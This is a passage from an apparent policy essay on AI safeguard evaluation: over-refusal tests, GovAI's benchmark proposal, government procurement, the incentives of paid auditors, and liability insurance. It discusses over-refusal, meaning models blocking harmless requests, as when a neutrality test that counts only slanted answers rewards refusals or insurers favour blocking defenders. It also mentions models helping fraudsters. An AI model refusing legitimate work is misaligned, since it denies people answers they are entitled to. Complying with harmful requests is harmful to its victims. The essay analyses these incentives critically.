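A small test of over-refusal can be quick. If a person takes two minutes to decide whether an answer is a refusal, checking 300 answers takes ten hours, compared with several weeks for the British institute's deeper tests. A regulator could therefore count refusals without giving up much other work, although it would need experts to find out whether a safeguard had weakened an answer without causing a refusal.

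Governments could also leave most of the work to developers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report their false-positive rates on harmless prompts and how well their safeguards stop biological misuse. GovAI wants them to use shared benchmarks so that outsiders can compare companies. Otherwise each developer could choose its own definition of a false positive, as Anthropic did when it excluded the harmless requests it blocks on purpose. BioTIER has already shown that a single set of prompts can be used to compare dozens of models.

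GovAI also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately. This would prevent a developer from using the experience of approved researchers on a trusted access programme to hide how often the model refuses everyone else. GovAI treats over-refusal as a matter of public interest because one of its four guiding principles is to preserve legitimate scientific use.

If the shared prompts are public, a developer could train its classifier to let exactly those prompts through. Keeping them secret helps, but perhaps not always. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers responded to one another over 40 rounds. In the simulation, hiding a benchmark's questions and how it weighted different abilities brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on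 a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These categories include several errors that users reward or can't detect. Over-refusal doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

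| Tester or proposal | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reason given for including or omitting over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Yes | Yes | None in the clauses on refusal |
| AI Security Institute's five steps | Yes | No | None |
| White House accord | Yes, for a few serious risks | No | None |
| MLCommons benchmark, version 0.5 | Yes | No | Too few resources |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Yes, in developers' reports | Comparing companies and protecting legitimate science |

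No tester in the table omits over-refusal tests on the assumption that customers will correct the problem. These testers therefore have no reason to check that assumption, and may not notice if it is false.

A regulator that did rely on customers to correct the error would find it hard to check whether they were doing so. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe customers' satisfaction directly and have to act on public information, incident reports and news coverage. Published refusal rates would be one of the few ways to check, but nobody would produce them if every tester left the error to customers.

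### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI models, and as buyers they can test for whatever they like. The US budget office's memo M-26-04 requires federal agencies to ensure that the models they use are ideologically neutral, truth-seeking and accurate, according to Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*.

This is consistent with the principle, because an agency that rejects an inaccurate model is a customer punishing an error. An agency can also detect errors that most customers can't. Forum AI, which works on tests for political bias, says bias may appear only after dozens of conversations or only for certain users. One person would probably miss it, but an agency could send a model thousands of questions and compare the answers. Other customers would benefit if the developer then corrected the model for everyone, but not if it made a separate version for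 the government.

Forum AI is mainly concerned that agencies may accept developers' own test results. If an agency did so, its spending would support developers' claims that it had not checked.

A badly designed test of neutrality could also increase over-refusal. Suppose an agency asks two models 100 questions about contested political issues. The first answers all of them and gives 10 slanted answers. The second refuses 80 and gives 2 slanted answers to the other 20. If the agency counts only slanted answers, the second model looks five times better, although a tenth of each model's answers are slanted and the second is much less useful. A test of accuracy that counts only false answers has the same weakness. An agency can avoid both problems by also counting refusals, and it has good reason to because its own staff need the answers.

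Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits even if their private customers never asked for them. An audit could test for over-refusal where it matters to the agency, for example by checking whether a model answers hospital staff's harmless questions about toxins.

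### Whether a paid auditor restores the missing incentive

When a model complies with harmful requests, its developer loses few customers, so someone else has to penalize the developer. Several American proposals would give part of this job to licensed private testers like those Hadfield and Freedman recommend. Developers would choose and pay these testers.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main US efforts to have independent verifiers check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. Connecticut passed a law this year for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. A California bill that would have protected certified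 developers from some lawsuits failed.

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes independent verification. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal treatment. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compares verification to a crash test. Crash tests leave buyers to judge how well a car drives. That works for cars because nobody buys one that won't start, but an AI model can still sell if it refuses to discuss a single subject.

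The White House accord also depends on private auditors. The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

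People who audit technology companies have criticised the arrangement. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both critics could profit from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, but the problem they describe results from who pays the auditors.

Suppose an auditor discovers a serious flaw. Let *V* be the future profit it expects from the developer, and *s* the chance of losing the developer's business if it reports the flaw. Let *L* be what the auditor would lose if it kept quiet and somebody exposed the flaw, and *q* the chance of that happening. An auditor that cares only about money will report the flaw if

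*q* × *L* > *s* × *V*.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's business is worth $5 million to its auditor, and there is a 40% chance that the developer will leave if the auditor reports honestly. Honesty would therefore cost the auditor $2 million on average. Keeping quiet would cost it only $400,000 on average if there were a 2% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million, so the auditor would keep quiet. The accord has only six signatories, so an auditor that specialised in leading developers would find it hard to replace one. A large firm with many other clients would have more to lose from a scandal.

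A government institute could change the auditor's decision by repeating some audits. If it repeated one in ten and always found the flaw, the chance of exposure would rise to about 12%. Silence would then cost the auditor about $2.4 million, so the auditor would do better to report the flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

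If every AI developer had to use the same testing body, none could switch to a more lenient one, but they could still jointly press it for easier tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay that proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

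Auditors also depend on developers for access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. Even when auditors have full access, their results may soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that system changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to withdraw conclusions automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

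Even an honest and current audit only provides information. Under the accord, which creates no new legal requirements, the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board. Directors who learn that their model helps fraudsters still have little commercial reason to fix it, unless they expect a lawsuit, a scandal or new regulation. Publishing the report might not be enough either, judging by the fines on British financial firms.

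Large customers could penalize developers for a bad audit. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that businesses may demand audits to make sure the models they buy work as promised and carry no hidden risks. But these buyers will mainly worry about risks to themselves, not about what the same model does for other users.

AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance instead of audits, because an insurer that judges a model too leniently loses its own money. Insurance would give developers a more direct incentive to prevent harm than an auditor's report does, except for harms that lawsuits handle badly, such as untraceable fraud or a pandemic.

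An insurer would also have a one-sided interest, because it pays when a model helps somebody cause harm but not when a refusal stops a defender from preventing harm. Suppose blocking a group of cybersecurity requests would reduce claims by $2 million a year but cost defenders $5 million, and the developer would lose $1 million in profit from those who left. If the insurer lowered the premium by $2 million, the developer would gain $1 million by blocking the requests, even though the block did more harm than good.
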